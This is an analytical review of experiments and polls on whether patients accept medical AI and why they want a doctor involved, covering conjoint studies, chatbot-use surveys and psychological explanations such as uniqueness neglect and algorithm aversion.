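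| Politically conservative | 0.65 | 0.52 to 0.81 |
| Religion important | 0.64 | 0.52 to 0.77 |
| Each step up a six-step education scale | 1.10 | 1.03 to 1.18 |
| Each additional year of age | 0.99 | 0.987 to 0.999 |
| Trust in AI companies | 1.29 | 1.23 to 1.36 |

The odds ratio for age is close to 1 because it covers a single year of age. Over 40 years, the interval compounds to between 0.59 and 0.96, so the difference between 30-year-old and 70-year-old respondents could be large or slight. The difference by religion is clearer. In the weighted results in the slides, 55% of people who said religion was not important to them chose Med-X, compared with 42% of those who said it was.

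Trust in AI companies probably matters more than Robertson and colleagues suggest. They write that it matters nearly as much as the accuracy statement, but respondents rated their trust from −5 to 5, and the odds ratio of 1.29 appears to be for a one-point difference. A two-point difference would then give an odds ratio of 1.66, larger than that of the accuracy statement. Respondents' trust in their own provider was not significantly associated with whether they chose AI or a human specialist.

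The differences by race in the table depend on what the researchers controlled for. When they controlled for demographics alone, the figures for Black respondents (0.84) and Native Americans (1.26) were not significant. Both became significant only after the researchers also controlled for trust in providers, hospitals and AI companies. The 0.73 for Black respondents therefore compares them with White respondents who reported similar trust. Robertson and colleagues suggest that the result for Black respondents reflects continued distrust, a lasting effect of structural racism. That may be part of the explanation, but their trust measures don't capture it. Similar shares of Black and White respondents trusted their provider (77% and 80%), and more Black than White respondents trusted AI companies (57% and 49%).

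The researchers call the Native American result a puzzle. The Native American sample was the smallest, and its members were older and more conservative than Native Americans nationally, which if anything should have made them less keen on Med-X.

They also repeated the analysis within each racial and ethnic group. The accuracy statement had a significant effect among White, Hispanic and Asian respondents but not among Black or Native American respondents, and the nudge had a significant effect only among Hispanic and Asian respondents. Each group had between 298 and 542 people. Testing eight features in five groups makes 40 comparisons, about two of which would look significant by chance, so these results are useful mainly as ideas for further research.

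Chen and Cui (2025) concluded from a later experiment, reported in *Impact of AI-Assisted Diagnosis on American Patients' Trust*, that patients prefer human-only expertise regardless of partisanship and demographics. The two findings can both be true, since every group can have this preference while some have it more strongly.

### The promise that did not help

Robertson and colleagues were most surprised by their result on the family doctor's role after the diagnosis. Half of the respondents read that the results would arrive in their patient portal the next day, with instructions on what to do next. The other half read the doctor's promise to discuss the results with them and incorporate them into "my ultimate opinion on what we should do next". The researchers expected this promise to make Med-X more attractive, because the AI would only inform a trusted doctor's decision.

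The experiment found no increase in the share choosing Med-X. The odds ratio was 0.88, a slight decrease, and the published standard error implies an interval of about 0.74 to 1.05. From a starting point of 45%, the share choosing Med-X would therefore end up between roughly 38% and 46%, which rules out a substantial gain.

The odds ratio for the doctor's promise doesn't measure how much patients care whether a doctor stays in charge, because the doctor promised to explain results "from either clinic". Suppose that the promise makes Med-X more attractive by an amount *a* and Dr. Williams by an amount *d*. The promise can change a respondent's choice only through the difference, *a* − *d*, and in the kind of statistical model the researchers used, the odds ratio is *e* raised to the power *a* − *d*. The odds ratio is therefore 1 if patients greatly value their doctor's explanation but value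 it equally after either clinic, and it is also 1 if they don't value the explanation at all. The counsellor, however, worked only at Med-X, so anything respondents liked about her counted in favour of Med-X alone.

The result does bear on whether a family doctor's involvement is worth more after a machine's diagnosis than after a specialist's. Robertson and colleagues reasonably expected that it would be, but they found no sign of it. This finding still calls for some caution, because a doctor who "incorporates" a result has not necessarily checked it, and respondents may have doubted that a family doctor could overrule a diagnosis of leukaemia from either source.

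The larger obstacle is that participants could not choose a specialist who uses AI. *Diverse Patient Perspectives on the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Healthcare Decisions*, an earlier version of the paper, describes the options as a specialist clinic run by an AI or one run by a human physician. Presumably some people who chose Dr. Williams would have been glad for the doctor to use the software, while others wanted no AI at all. Some who chose Med-X might also have preferred the combination. The experiment cannot distinguish these groups, so it does not measure how many people want a doctor to control an AI tool. Kirchberger's survey and the 43-country survey did offer a doctor who works with AI, and many respondents preferred that option.

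An abstract on the website of the We Robot 2021 conference describes a design in which the researchers vary whether the physician defers to the AI or can override it, and whether the patient learns about the AI at all. The published experiment varied neither, and all of its respondents knew about the AI, so it doesn't test the effect of physician control or of telling patients about the AI. Later researchers did vary whether a clinician was present, and according to the University of Michigan's *Patients willing to accept AI as long as doctor is nearby*, a clinician's presence made people significantly more likely to choose medical AI.

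Some of the confusion about the study came from a University of Arizona Health Sciences press release, which says that many people put faith in AI if it is "monitored and guided by human touch". The counsellor and the nudging doctor provided a human touch, but neither monitored the AI. The doctor's promise, which came closest to supervision, had no significant effect. The release also says that acceptance rose "on re-questioning", but the researchers compared different people and did not ask anyone to choose again.

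The paper's introduction includes a sentence about AI being acceptable if physicians "ultimately remain in control", which refers to a 2020 study of neurosurgery patients and their relatives by Palmisciano and colleagues. In a University of Arizona Health Sciences interview, *Paging Dr. Robot* (2023), the physician and co-author Marvin Slepian called AI a tool that is "not running the show" and said the patient makes the final decision about treatment. This is his view of good practice, and the experiment did not test it.

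### Exclusions, imagination and timing

The study is careful by the usual standards, and Shi and colleagues gave it 5, the top score on their checklist for methodological quality. That score means the researchers carried out the study well, but it doesn't make a choice between two clinics a measure of anything else.

The researchers registered their analysis plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick an analysis for its striking result, but they departed from the plan in one respect. As planned, they left out of the main analysis anyone who couldn't recall the disease in the story or reported not understanding it, which reduced the sample to 2,472. They had also planned to exclude people who knew the disease from working in health care or from their own or a close contact's illness. But this described 998 people, twice as many for sleep apnoea as for leukaemia, and removing them would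 have unbalanced the experiment and weakened the comparisons between groups. The researchers kept them and adjusted for familiarity statistically. Changing a plan after seeing the data is a reason for some suspicion, but they also published the analysis with the planned exclusions, and the same three features were significant.

The respondents were imagining an illness, and the study covered only two diseases and no emergencies. The researchers also point out that a given real system may not have the features they gave Med-X, such as proven superiority to specialists.

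The timing matters at least as much, because YouGov collected the answers almost two years before OpenAI released ChatGPT, when few respondents could have talked to an AI about their symptoms. Robertson and colleagues thought that familiarity might make patients more accepting of AI and that a scandal might make them less so. The recent fall in openness to AI in the Ohio State polls suggests that growing use has not simply made people more accepting. Robertson and colleagues note in their slides that the experiment would be easy to repeat. A new version with a third option, a specialist who uses the AI and can overrule it, would measure the demand for physician control that people have read into the original.

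## What will patients trade for a doctor's involvement?

Robertson and colleagues had people choose either a specialist or an AI. Other experiments include both in the same visit and vary what each contributes. They show that a doctor's involvement matters a great deal to patients, but whether it matters more than the AI's accuracy depends mostly on how inaccurate the AI might be.

### From repeated choices to weights

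The arithmetic behind a conjoint experiment is easiest to see in an invented pair of visits:

| Feature | Visit A | Visit B |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor present | Yes | No |
| Accuracy of the AI | Like a general practitioner's | Like a specialist's |

Someone who picks visit A cares more about the doctor than about the extra accuracy, but one choice doesn't show how much more. Suppose 1,000 people each choose between two such visits, and a computer randomly sets both features of each visit. They see 2,000 visits in total, about half with a doctor. If they pick 600 of the 1,000 visits with a doctor and 400 of the 1,000 without, the doctor raises a visit's chance of being picked by 20 percentage points, from 40% to 60%. The more accurate AI was equally common in both groups of visits, so it can't explain the gap.

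The researcher then sorts the same 2,000 visits by accuracy. If people picked 550 of the 1,000 visits with specialist-level AI and 450 of the other 1,000, specialist-level accuracy raises the share picked by 10 percentage points, half as much as a doctor's involvement does.

The 10 points apply only to an improvement from a general practitioner's accuracy to a specialist's. If the weaker AI had been no better than chance, accuracy would have counted for far more, even with the respondents' preferences unchanged.

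### A clinician, an AI and a rash

Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*. They asked 3,000 US adults to imagine having a rash that could be dry skin, psoriasis or scabies. At a medical facility, a booth photographs the rash and an AI makes an initial diagnosis. Each respondent chose between two versions of this visit six times and rated their trust in each diagnosis from 1 to 5. In total, respondents compared 36,000 visits in 18,000 choices.

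Six features varied at random: approval of the AI by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), certification by the Mayo Clinic, certification by the local hospital, the AI's performance, its training data, and whether a clinician was present.

| Feature of the visit | Compared with | Change in the chance of being picked | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI better than a specialist | AI worse than a general practitioner | 32.5 points | 31.0 to 33.9 |
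| AI about as good as a specialist | AI worse than a general practitioner | 24.8 points | 23.4 to 26.2 |
| AI about as good as a general practitioner | AI worse than a general practitioner | 19.1 points | 17.7 to 20.5 |
| Clinician present | No clinician | 18.4 points | 17.3 to 19.5 |
| Representative training data | No information | 11.9 points | 10.6 to 13.1 |
| FDA approval | No approval | 11.1 points | 10.1 to 12.1 |
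| Mayo Clinic certification | No certification | 11.1 points | 10.1 to 12.1 |
| Local hospital certification | No certification | 7.8 points | 6.8 to 8.8 |

These figures are percentage points, although the paper says respondents were "18.4% more likely" to choose a visit with a clinician. Respondents chose one visit from each pair, so they chose half of all visits, and about half of the visits had a clinician. A gap of 18.4 points therefore means they chose about 59% of the visits with a clinician and 41% of those without. Having a clinician made a visit about 45% more likely to be chosen.

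Bracic and colleagues conclude that performance mattered most, and over the full range they tested it did. But more than half of the 32.5 points comes from improving the AI from worse than a general practitioner to about as good as one. Improving it further, to better than a specialist, adds only 13.4 points, less than the 18.4 points from having a clinician. Suppose people choose between a visit with a clinician and an AI as good as a general practitioner, and a visit with no clinician but an AI better than a specialist. If the effects simply add up, about 55% would choose the visit with the clinician. The design can't confirm that the effects add up, because it measures each feature's average effect and not particular combinations.

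The trust ratings followed a similar pattern. Wighton (2026), in *Medical AI*, reports that trust was 0.68 points higher when the AI was better than a specialist than when it was worse than a general practitioner. That is a moderate gain on a scale of 1 to 5. The one notable difference was that an AI as good as a general practitioner raised trust more than a clinician's presence did, whereas the two had nearly the same effect on which visit people picked. Perhaps some respondents wanted a clinician for reasons other than a more reliable diagnosis, such as having someone to talk to.

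The experiment is less informative about what patients want the clinician to do. Bracic and colleagues describe a clinician who can evaluate, change or reject the AI's recommendation, but respondents read only "Clinician present during the visit", followed by yes or no. Some may have imagined a dermatologist checking the diagnosis, and others a nurse in the room. The 18.4 points therefore measure the value respondents placed on a clinician's presence, and only part of that value, if any, comes from the clinician having the final say.

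Respondents also couldn't refuse AI, since all the visits used it, so the experiment didn't measure whether patients accept it. Nor did respondents always require a clinician, as they picked two in five of the visits that had none. The headline of the University of Michigan release, that patients will accept AI "as long as doctor is nearby", is therefore too strong.

### A label for a smartwatch

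Zhu, Stroud and colleagues (2026), in *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care*, studied what a label on an AI device should tell patients. Their 340 US volunteers imagined that their provider had recommended a smartwatch and phone app to detect atrial fibrillation, an irregular and often very fast heartbeat that can lead to blood clots. They compared 16 pairs of labels and said which device they would trust more and which they would be more likely to use. The labels varied in eight ways:

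| What the label said | Gain in trust | Gain in willingness to use |
|---|---|---|
| A provider verifies the results (or no mention of this) | 15.5 points | 17.9 points |
| The AI improves on usual care (or no mention) | 14.1 points | 15.6 points |
| High accuracy (or low) | 16.6 points | 14.9 points |
| A regulator has approved it (or no mention) | 19.3 points | 13.3 points |
| Patients opt in to data sharing (or must opt out) | 9.0 points | 10.9 points |
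| Experts endorse it (or no mention) | 7.3 points | 9.0 points |
| External testing (or internal) | 2.8 points | 3.6 points |
| Proactive safety checks (or reactive) | 0.1 points | 0.7 points |

Provider oversight ranked first for willingness to use the device but third for trust, behind regulatory approval and accuracy. Its first-place ranking is uncertain because its 95% interval (15.0 to 20.8 points) overlaps with the interval for the AI's added value (13.3 to 17.9).

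The comparison also probably understates how much patients value a provider's involvement. Labels that left out oversight did not say that nobody would check the results. Every label also told patients to talk to their doctor after an alert, and a provider had recommended the device in every case. The comparison therefore measures only the added value of having a provider verify the results.

Mentioning oversight affected some groups much more than others. It raised willingness to use the device by 30.1 points among people aged 55 or over, compared with 13 to 14 points among younger people. The increase was 25.3 points among people with little or moderate familiarity with AI and 9.6 points among those who knew it well. The older group had only 92 people, but a gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance. If familiarity itself makes oversight matter less, demand for oversight may fall as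 AI spreads. But people who choose to learn about AI may have been less worried about it from the start.

In a second experiment, the same volunteers rated four labels one at a time, which is closer to how a doctor usually recommends a single device. Mentioning oversight multiplied the odds of a higher rating for willingness to use the device by 1.47, compared with 1.59 for high accuracy and 1.73 for regulatory approval. It had no significant effect on trust in the device's results. However, Zhu and colleagues adjusted these figures for how credible people found the label. Because mentioning oversight made the label more credible, the adjustment may have removed some of its effect.

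The volunteers came from a research registry, and 78% had at least a bachelor's degree. Accuracy and regulatory approval had much larger effects on people who read health information easily, so a less educated sample might have ranked oversight higher.

### The Danish experiment

The doctor mattered much more to respondents in an earlier study. In *Population Preferences for Performance and Explainability of Artificial Intelligence in Health*, Ploug, Sundby and colleagues (2021) asked 1,027 Danish adults to choose between AI systems that a hospital might use to diagnose or treat them. The sample was close to representative, and 61% of those invited completed the survey. In each of 12 rounds, respondents chose one of three systems or "None of these".

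Whether the physician or the system was responsible for the final decision carried 46.8% of the total weight. The quality of the explanation carried 27.3%, whether anyone had tested the system for discrimination carried 14.8%, and the system's performance carried only 6.6%. Whether the system suggested diagnoses or treatments carried 3.0%, and the severity of the diseases hospitals used it for carried 1.5%.

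These percentages are shares of a total, so they aren't comparable with the percentage points in the American studies. The researchers estimated a score for how much each version of each feature adds to a system's appeal. A responsible physician scored 1.90. Dividing that by 4.06, the sum of the best scores for all six features, gives the 46.8%. The share for performance is low because its best version, an AI "significantly better" than a physician, scored only 0.27.

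Ploug and colleagues recognise that this result reflects their study's design. They never described an AI as performing worse than a physician, because they expected that no hospital would introduce such a system. They therefore found that Danes would give up improvements beyond a physician's level of performance to keep a physician responsible. The result doesn't show that Danes would accept an AI that performed worse than a physician if a physician were responsible for it.

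*Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* (Toh, Chan and colleagues, 2025) adapted the Danish survey for Singapore and surveyed 596 people between August and October 2023. Responsibility again came first, but with 31.5%. Explanation had 27.7%, testing for discrimination 15.9% and performance about 9%.

A responsible doctor had a smaller share of the weight in people's choices in Singapore than in Denmark, but part of the difference may come from how the shares were calculated. Toh and colleagues appear to have calculated the shares for each person and then averaged them, while the Danish figures match a calculation from average scores. If half of respondents want AI only for minor illness and the other half want it for severe illness too, their scores cancel out in the Danish calculation and severity gets almost no weight. In the Singapore calculation, both halves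 add to the weight for severity. Severity had a share of about 11% in Singapore, compared with 1.5% in Denmark, and since the shares must add up to 100%, this left less for the other factors, including a responsible doctor.

### Why the rankings differ

| Study | Imagined care | What the doctor does | Weight of the doctor | Range of the AI's performance | Weight of performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
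| Bracic and colleagues | Diagnosis of a rash | Is present | 18.4 points | Worse than a general practitioner to better than a specialist | 32.5 points |
| Zhu and colleagues, willingness to use | Smartwatch for heart rhythm | Verifies results | 17.9 points | Low to high accuracy | 14.9 points |
| Ploug and colleagues | Hospital diagnosis or treatment | Is responsible for the decision | 46.8% of total | As good as a physician to significantly better | 6.6% of total |
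| Toh and colleagues | Hospital diagnosis or treatment | Is responsible for the decision | 31.5% of total | As good as a doctor to much better | About 9% of total |

Much of the disagreement comes from the range of AI performance tested. If one counts only the part of the American rash experiment in which the AI is at least as good as a general practitioner, performance is worth 13.4 points and the clinician 18.4, so the doctor comes first there too. Both results suggest that patients want an AI that meets a doctor's standard and that, once it does, many of them value a doctor's involvement more than further accuracy. The modest effect of the accuracy statement in Robertson and colleagues' experiment is consistent with this. Busch and colleagues' question couldn't reveal such a trade because it assumed equal accuracy.

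The doctor's role also differs. Taking responsibility for a decision about hospital treatment is a much bigger contribution than being present while a booth photographs a rash. The choice was also starker in Denmark, where the alternative to a responsible physician was a machine that was itself responsible. It is hard to see whom a patient could hold to account in that case.

The condition may matter too, but these studies can't show how much. Participants valued a doctor's involvement at about 18 points in both American experiments, although one involved a rash, which is a moderate risk, and the other an irregular heartbeat, which can cause a stroke. The similarity may be a coincidence because the experiments used different samples, wording and versions of the doctor's role.

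The effects of country and time can't be separated either, because the Danish team ran its focus groups in 2019 and the Singapore survey took place after ChatGPT had made AI familiar. Higher trust in doctors doesn't explain why Danes gave them more weight, since 95% of the Singapore respondents had at least some trust in physicians, compared with 89% in Denmark. The Danish survey's introduction may have contributed. It warned that AI systems sometimes make errors or treat patients unfairly and can be hard to explain. That could have drawn attention to a responsible physician, explanations and testing for discrimination, which ranked first, second and third.

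### What people do with chatbots

None of these experiments required patients to spend extra money or time to involve a doctor. In practice, patients often have to, and many people ask a chatbot first.

West Health's *Millions of Americans Now Consult AI* (2026) reports a Gallup survey of 5,660 US adults from October to December 2025. About a quarter had used AI for health information or advice in the previous 30 days. Of these recent users, 59% said one reason was to do their own research before seeing a doctor, and 56% to do it afterwards. Most did see one, since 84% still saw a provider. But 14% said that because of what the AI told them, they had not seen a provider whom they would otherwise have seen. This works out at 3% to 4% of all adults. (West Health's own projection of 14 million people looks too high, because 14% of the 66 million users it reports is about 9 million.)

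In a February and March 2026 poll by KFF (2026), a health policy organisation, 32% of adults said they had used AI for health advice in the past year, while 80% had asked a health professional. Of those who had asked AI about their physical health, 58% later followed up with a doctor, compared with 42% of those who had asked about their mental health. People who didn't follow up weren't necessarily replacing a doctor with AI, because some symptoms go away and some questions don't need a doctor.

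Pew Research Center's *From diagnoses to treatments why Americans use AI chatbots for health* (2026) found that 25% of US adults use chatbots to work out what is causing symptoms, 22% to learn more about a doctor's diagnosis and 15% to help decide whether to go to a doctor. In the same sample, 63% wanted more say over whether providers use AI in their care, according to Pew's full results, *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026). Only 34% use chatbots for any of the health reasons in the survey, according to Salud America's *Chatbot Diagnosis*. Because 34% and 63% add up to less than 100%, the two groups could in theory be entirely separate. Some overlap is very likely, but these totals don't show how much.

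### Is this a contradiction?

Most people who use AI for health questions don't give up a doctor's involvement. Someone who looks up a diagnosis before or after an appointment still has a doctor who makes the diagnosis, and may get more out of the visit. In the Gallup survey, 46% of recent users said that AI had made them more confident in talking to a provider. A patient can also, without contradiction, want a doctor to decide about AI that a hospital uses while deciding alone how to use a chatbot at home.

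The behaviour of people who skip the doctor is harder to reconcile with the surveys, but money explains part of it. Among recent users in the Gallup survey, 27% said they had not wanted to pay for a visit and 14% said they couldn't. Being unable to pay was a reason for 32% of users with incomes below $24,000, but for only 2% of those with incomes of $180,000 or more. Someone who asks a chatbot because a doctor costs $150 may still prefer the doctor at the same price. Their choice shows what they can afford, or what they are willing to pay for a doctor's judgement, and the experiments measured neither.

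Access also matters. KFF found that 18% of users, and 38% of those under 30, had turned to AI largely because they had no regular provider or couldn't get an appointment. In the Gallup survey, 42% wanted help outside normal hours, when a chatbot is often the only option. The survey also found that 21% had felt dismissed or ignored by a provider in the past, though these patients may have had a doctor available.

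Lower stakes probably help explain it too, although the evidence is thinner. The most common topics in the Gallup survey were nutrition or exercise (59%) and physical symptoms (58%), but 46% of users had asked about the side effects of medicines and 38% about a diagnosis or condition. In *Why so many Americans are using AI for health guidance*, Swenson and Sanders (2026) interviewed an assistant principal who works up to 70 hours a week, lacks the time for things she feels are minor, and uses chatbots to decide whether an ailment is worth an appointment. They also interviewed a woman with a family history of breast cancer who considers a chatbot too risky. But she can ask doctors in her husband's family, so even in these two cases it is hard to separate the stakes from access to doctors.

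Use isn't good evidence of trust either. Only 4% of the recent users in the Gallup survey strongly trusted the accuracy of AI's health information, another 29% trusted it somewhat, and 34% distrusted it. KFF's figure is much higher, with 69% of those who used AI for physical health trusting it at least "a fair amount". But Gallup also let people say they neither trusted nor distrusted it, and a third did.

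Some users seem to care little about having a doctor involved. In KFF's poll, 18% of users said a major reason they asked AI was that they found its information as reliable as a provider's. They may well be happy without a doctor, at least for the questions they ask.

The more serious conflict arises when people use a chatbot to decide whether to see a doctor at all. A patient may want a doctor to make the final diagnosis but still stay at home because a chatbot's answer described the symptom as harmless. No doctor then sees the case, so nobody can correct the answer if it is wrong.

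## Why do patients want a doctor in charge?

Many people do without a doctor when an appointment costs too much or takes too long to get. This suggests they want a doctor for particular benefits, and researchers have proposed several. Patients may fear that a machine will miss what is unusual about them, or feel they understand a doctor's decisions better than a machine's. They may want somebody to take responsibility, or somebody to comfort them. They may forgive people's mistakes more easily than machines', or distrust the organisations behind the software. Only some of these reasons require the doctor to have the final say. Most of the original experiments on them are older than ChatGPT.

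### The fear of being an exception

Suppose the patient with the nodule has lungs scarred by an old infection. Software that is right about most patients may still be wrong about her, and she may suspect that its assessment will be based on people whose lungs look nothing like hers. Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2019), in *Resistance to medical Artificial Intelligence*, use the term "uniqueness neglect" for the concern that an AI is less able than a human to take account of a patient's own characteristics and circumstances.

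Their participants were less likely to use care from an AI than the same care from an equally good human, and would pay more to switch from the AI to the human than the other way round. People who saw themselves as more unusual resisted AI more. The resistance disappeared when the researchers described the AI's care as personalised, when the care was for somebody else, or when the AI only supported a doctor's decision.

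The result for other people's care is the best evidence for uniqueness neglect, because people who simply thought AI was bad at medicine should have objected to its use for others too. The result for AI that supports a doctor is harder to interpret. A doctor who makes the decision can consider the patient's circumstances and also answer for the decision, and either could explain why the resistance disappeared.

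The size of the effect led to a dispute. In three of the experiments, participants compared a human provider with a second provider, who was either another human or a computer. They answered on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant no preference and higher numbers favoured the second provider. When the computer and the human performed equally well, participants preferred the human. Pezzo and Beckstead (2020), in *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider*, pointed out what happened when the computer performed better:

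| Care | Computer slightly better | Computer much better |
|---|---|---|
| Screening for skin cancer | 4.64 | 5.97 |
| Triage in a possible emergency | 4.75 | 5.54 |
| Surgery to implant a pacemaker | 5.25 | 5.48 |

All six averages are above 4, so participants preferred the better computer to the worse human. Pezzo and Beckstead also compared partial eta squared, which measures how much of the variation in answers a factor explains after setting aside the other factors. It ranged from 0.445 to 0.479 for performance and from 0.131 to 0.222 for whether the second provider was human.

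Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2020) replied in *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute in a compensatory decision process* that they had never claimed people always reject AI. In their view, people see AI as a disadvantage, but one that better performance or a lower price can outweigh. The two teams therefore agree on the main point. Participants preferred a better computer to a worse human, though less strongly than they preferred a better human to a worse one.

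The reply also reproduces the results of a conjoint experiment in which participants chose among three providers. Being a robot lowered a provider's score by an average of 29.8 points, slightly more than the 26.5 points for accuracy, but accuracy varied only between 81% and 87%. The standard deviation of the robot's score was 52.2, so participants differed widely. If the scores followed a bell curve, about 28% of participants would have preferred the robot at the same accuracy and price.

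Personalising the AI may not reliably overcome patients' reluctance to rely on it. In Robertson and colleagues' experiment, promising a tailored plan had no significant effect. Penn State's *Patients may not take advice from AI doctors who know their names* describes a chatbot experiment that began with 295 people. Patients found an AI doctor more intrusive, and were less likely to follow its advice, when it used their first names and mentioned their medical history. They expected human doctors to remember them. This result does not refute uniqueness neglect, because knowing a patient's name is different from tailoring her treatment.

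Better evidence about the software might help more. One participant in the focus groups for *Patient information needs for transparent and trustworthy cardiovascular artificial intelligence* wanted to know that the tests had included "people like me". This is a sensible request, and a good trial could satisfy it. A patient with scarred lungs who learned that the software had performed well on hundreds of lungs like theirs would have much less reason to want a doctor to overrule it.

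### The feeling of understanding doctors

Few patients could explain how a radiologist tells a nodule from a blood vessel, but many may feel that they roughly know. Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge (2021) argue in *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence* that this illusion of understanding makes people more reluctant to use algorithms, because they realise that they don't understand how an algorithm reaches a decision but not that the same is true of a doctor.

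To test the idea, the researchers asked people to rate how well they understood the way a doctor or an algorithm checks skin scans for cancer, then to write down the steps and rate their understanding again. An earlier poster on the research, Cadario (2020), gives the averages on a scale from 1 to 7. After people tried to explain the process, the rating fell from 5.08 to 4.52 for doctors, but only from 3.99 to 3.83 for algorithms. People had noticed how little they knew, but this closed only a little over a third of the gap between doctors and algorithms.

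Two further experiments tested whether an explanation would make people more willing to use an algorithm. Some participants saw a diagram of the process, such as one showing the algorithm comparing a photo of a mole with libraries of harmless and cancerous moles. In one experiment, participants who saw no diagram were 0.57 points less willing to use the algorithm than the doctor, and the gap was 0.01 with a diagram. In the other experiment, the gap shrank from 1.08 to 0.58. The diagrams did not make people less willing to use the doctor.

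The researchers then bought Google advertisements for a skin cancer app. People clicked on an ad 6.36% of the time when it included the detail that the algorithm compared the shape, size and colour of moles, and 3.29% of the time when it didn't. The difference is large, but clicking on an ad is a much smaller step than relying on an app's diagnosis, and the more specific version may have just been a better ad. People also didn't have to choose between the app and a doctor.

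This reason for wanting a doctor rests partly on a mistaken belief about doctors, which can be corrected without giving a doctor the final say. A diagram did much to correct it, and a nurse or doctor who explains the software could presumably do the same. In the cardiovascular focus groups, 31 of the 42 people thought it important for their provider to explain how they had used an AI result to make a decision.

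A good explanation may also make people feel they understand when they don't. The diagram of the moles doesn't show when the comparison fails. Chatbots could strengthen this feeling, because they give fluent explanations on request whether or not those explanations are correct.

### Somebody to answer for the decision

The idea that doctors relieve patients of responsibility is older than modern medical AI. In *Do patients trust computers?*, Promberger and Baron (2006) asked people to imagine deciding whether to have an operation. Participants were more likely to follow a physician's recommendation than a computer program's. They also said they would feel less responsible if they followed a recommendation than if they went against it, and a physician's recommendation relieved them of more responsibility than a computer's did.

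This difference in felt responsibility partly explained their greater readiness to follow the physician. But the researchers only measured the feeling and did not vary it, so the evidence that it caused the choice is weaker than the evidence from Cadario and colleagues' diagrams. In a second study, participants also trusted the physician more to make a good recommendation, which may explain much of the preference.

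In that second study, people wanted more control over the decision when the advice or decision came from a computer. They also wanted more control when they had to accept a decision than when they only received a recommendation. A doctor's final say may therefore partly substitute for the control patients would otherwise want.

Patients may be relying on doctors to accept more responsibility than doctors want. *From Assistance to Autonomy* (Dina, Tent and colleagues, 2026), a review of earlier research, reports that the public mostly holds physicians responsible for harm in AI-assisted care, while physicians more often assign liability to developers and institutions. People also blame institutions more when something goes wrong in care involving AI, unless clinicians have visibly engaged with the software's output.

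Dina and colleagues are planning an experiment on how this responsibility shifts. They hope to recruit 300 Romanian adults, who will imagine needing surgery to reconstruct their face after an injury. The AI's part grows over four scenarios, from analysing the scans to writing a plan that the surgeon rarely changes. Participants will rate how responsible the surgeon, the hospital and the AI's developer are, and how much they attribute to unavoidable medical uncertainty. The researchers expect participants to shift responsibility from the surgeon to the developer as the AI becomes more autonomous. They published the study plan in September 2026, before collecting any data.

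There is some evidence that patients react to a change in who decides. *More AI, Less Care-Seeking?* describes a national survey experiment on family doctor services in China. People's intention to seek care stayed fairly stable while AI played a small part and dropped sharply once AI became the main decision-maker. The researchers think that authority and visible accountability matter here as much as accuracy. The drop could also have occurred simply because people thought a doctor would catch the AI's mistakes. It was smaller when the researchers described the AI as a specifically medical model, which supports this simpler explanation.

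Some patients would probably still want a doctor to be responsible even if the software were proven more accurate. A patient who loses part of a healthy lung may want the person who made the decision to explain it and apologize, however rare such errors are. The Riyadh patients' views fit this, since they were nearly indifferent about who reads the scan but firmly believed that humans remain responsible.

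### Comfort and attention

In the Cologne survey, Lennartz and colleagues also asked patients how well doctors and AI could perform seven tasks. Patients rated each from 1 to 5:

| Task | Doctor | AI | Doctor's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relieving worries and anxieties | 4.15 | 2.16 | 1.98 |
| Proposing the right treatment | 4.08 | 3.30 | 0.78 |
| Giving all the relevant information | 4.08 | 3.38 | 0.70 |
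| Making an accurate diagnosis | 3.91 | 3.27 | 0.63 |
| Gathering the medical history | 3.81 | 3.38 | 0.43 |
| Giving the patient enough time | 3.55 | 3.25 | 0.30 |
| Planning treatment by the latest science | 3.71 | 3.96 | −0.26 |

Patients rated doctors above AI on both accurate diagnosis and relieving worries, but the gap was three times as large for relieving worries. They thought AI would keep up with the latest science better than doctors would. They rated doctors lowest on giving them enough time, which suggests they knew how short appointments can be and still thought doctors were much better at calming them.

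The ratings measure how well patients thought doctors and AI could do each task, not how much each task mattered to them. A patient can think an AI is very bad at comforting people and not mind if it only reads her scan. Robertson and colleagues found that adding a counsellor made the AI clinic more attractive, which is better evidence that attention affects patients' choices.

Patients who said they knew more about AI rated it somewhat better at relieving worries. The correlation was 0.31, the strongest Lennartz and colleagues reported for the seven tasks, but it accounts for only about 10% of the variation in ratings. These patients answered before chatbots were common, so the gap may well be smaller now.

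A more recent result suggests a reversal, at least for written answers. Hedrih (2025), in *Startling study finds people overtrust AI-generated medical advice*, reports that people could not tell a language model's answers from a doctor's and preferred the model's. But people react differently when they believe they know the source. In the two experiments in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, 2,280 participants rated identical advice as less empathetic when it was labelled as written by AI, alone or with a physician.

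Patients may like an AI's words and still want them to come from a person. Shyam Sundar, a researcher on the chatbot experiment at Penn State, suggests that a machine's question about how a patient feels can seem hollow because machines cannot feel. Digital Health Insights describes a study whose participants tended to rate AI answers as more complete and accurate than doctors' answers but still preferred to have a physician involved in their care.

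Patients need a doctor who is present and listens to feel comforted, but she doesn't have to overrule anything. She could sit with the patient and explain a diagnosis that the software made alone. In *Consumer Perspectives on Trust in and Benefits of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, one participant said they would "just listen to it" if their doctor gave them a diagnosis based on AI. Another found the idea of a computer replacing the family doctor frightening.

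### Mistakes by machines and mistakes by people

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey argued in *Algorithm aversion* (2015) that people wrongly avoid algorithms after seeing them make mistakes. People who forgive a human forecaster for the same mistakes may choose the human even when the algorithm is more accurate. In 2018, Dietvorst and colleagues found that people accept an imperfect algorithm more readily when they can adjust its output.

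Neither finding applies directly to patients. Most people in surveys about medical AI have not seen the software make a mistake, so seeing one can't easily explain their first reaction to it. It better explains what might happen after a publicised failure. And a forecaster who adjusts an algorithm keeps some control herself, whereas a patient has to trust the doctor's adjustment.

The aversion is also not universal. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) concluded in *Algorithm appreciation* that people prefer algorithmic to human judgement. Dina and colleagues' review helps to reconcile these conflicting findings. People's reactions depend on the task, the stakes, how visible the algorithm's errors are and how much control humans keep. Aversion is strongest when a decision is consequential, subjective or concerns the body, and medical decisions are often all three.

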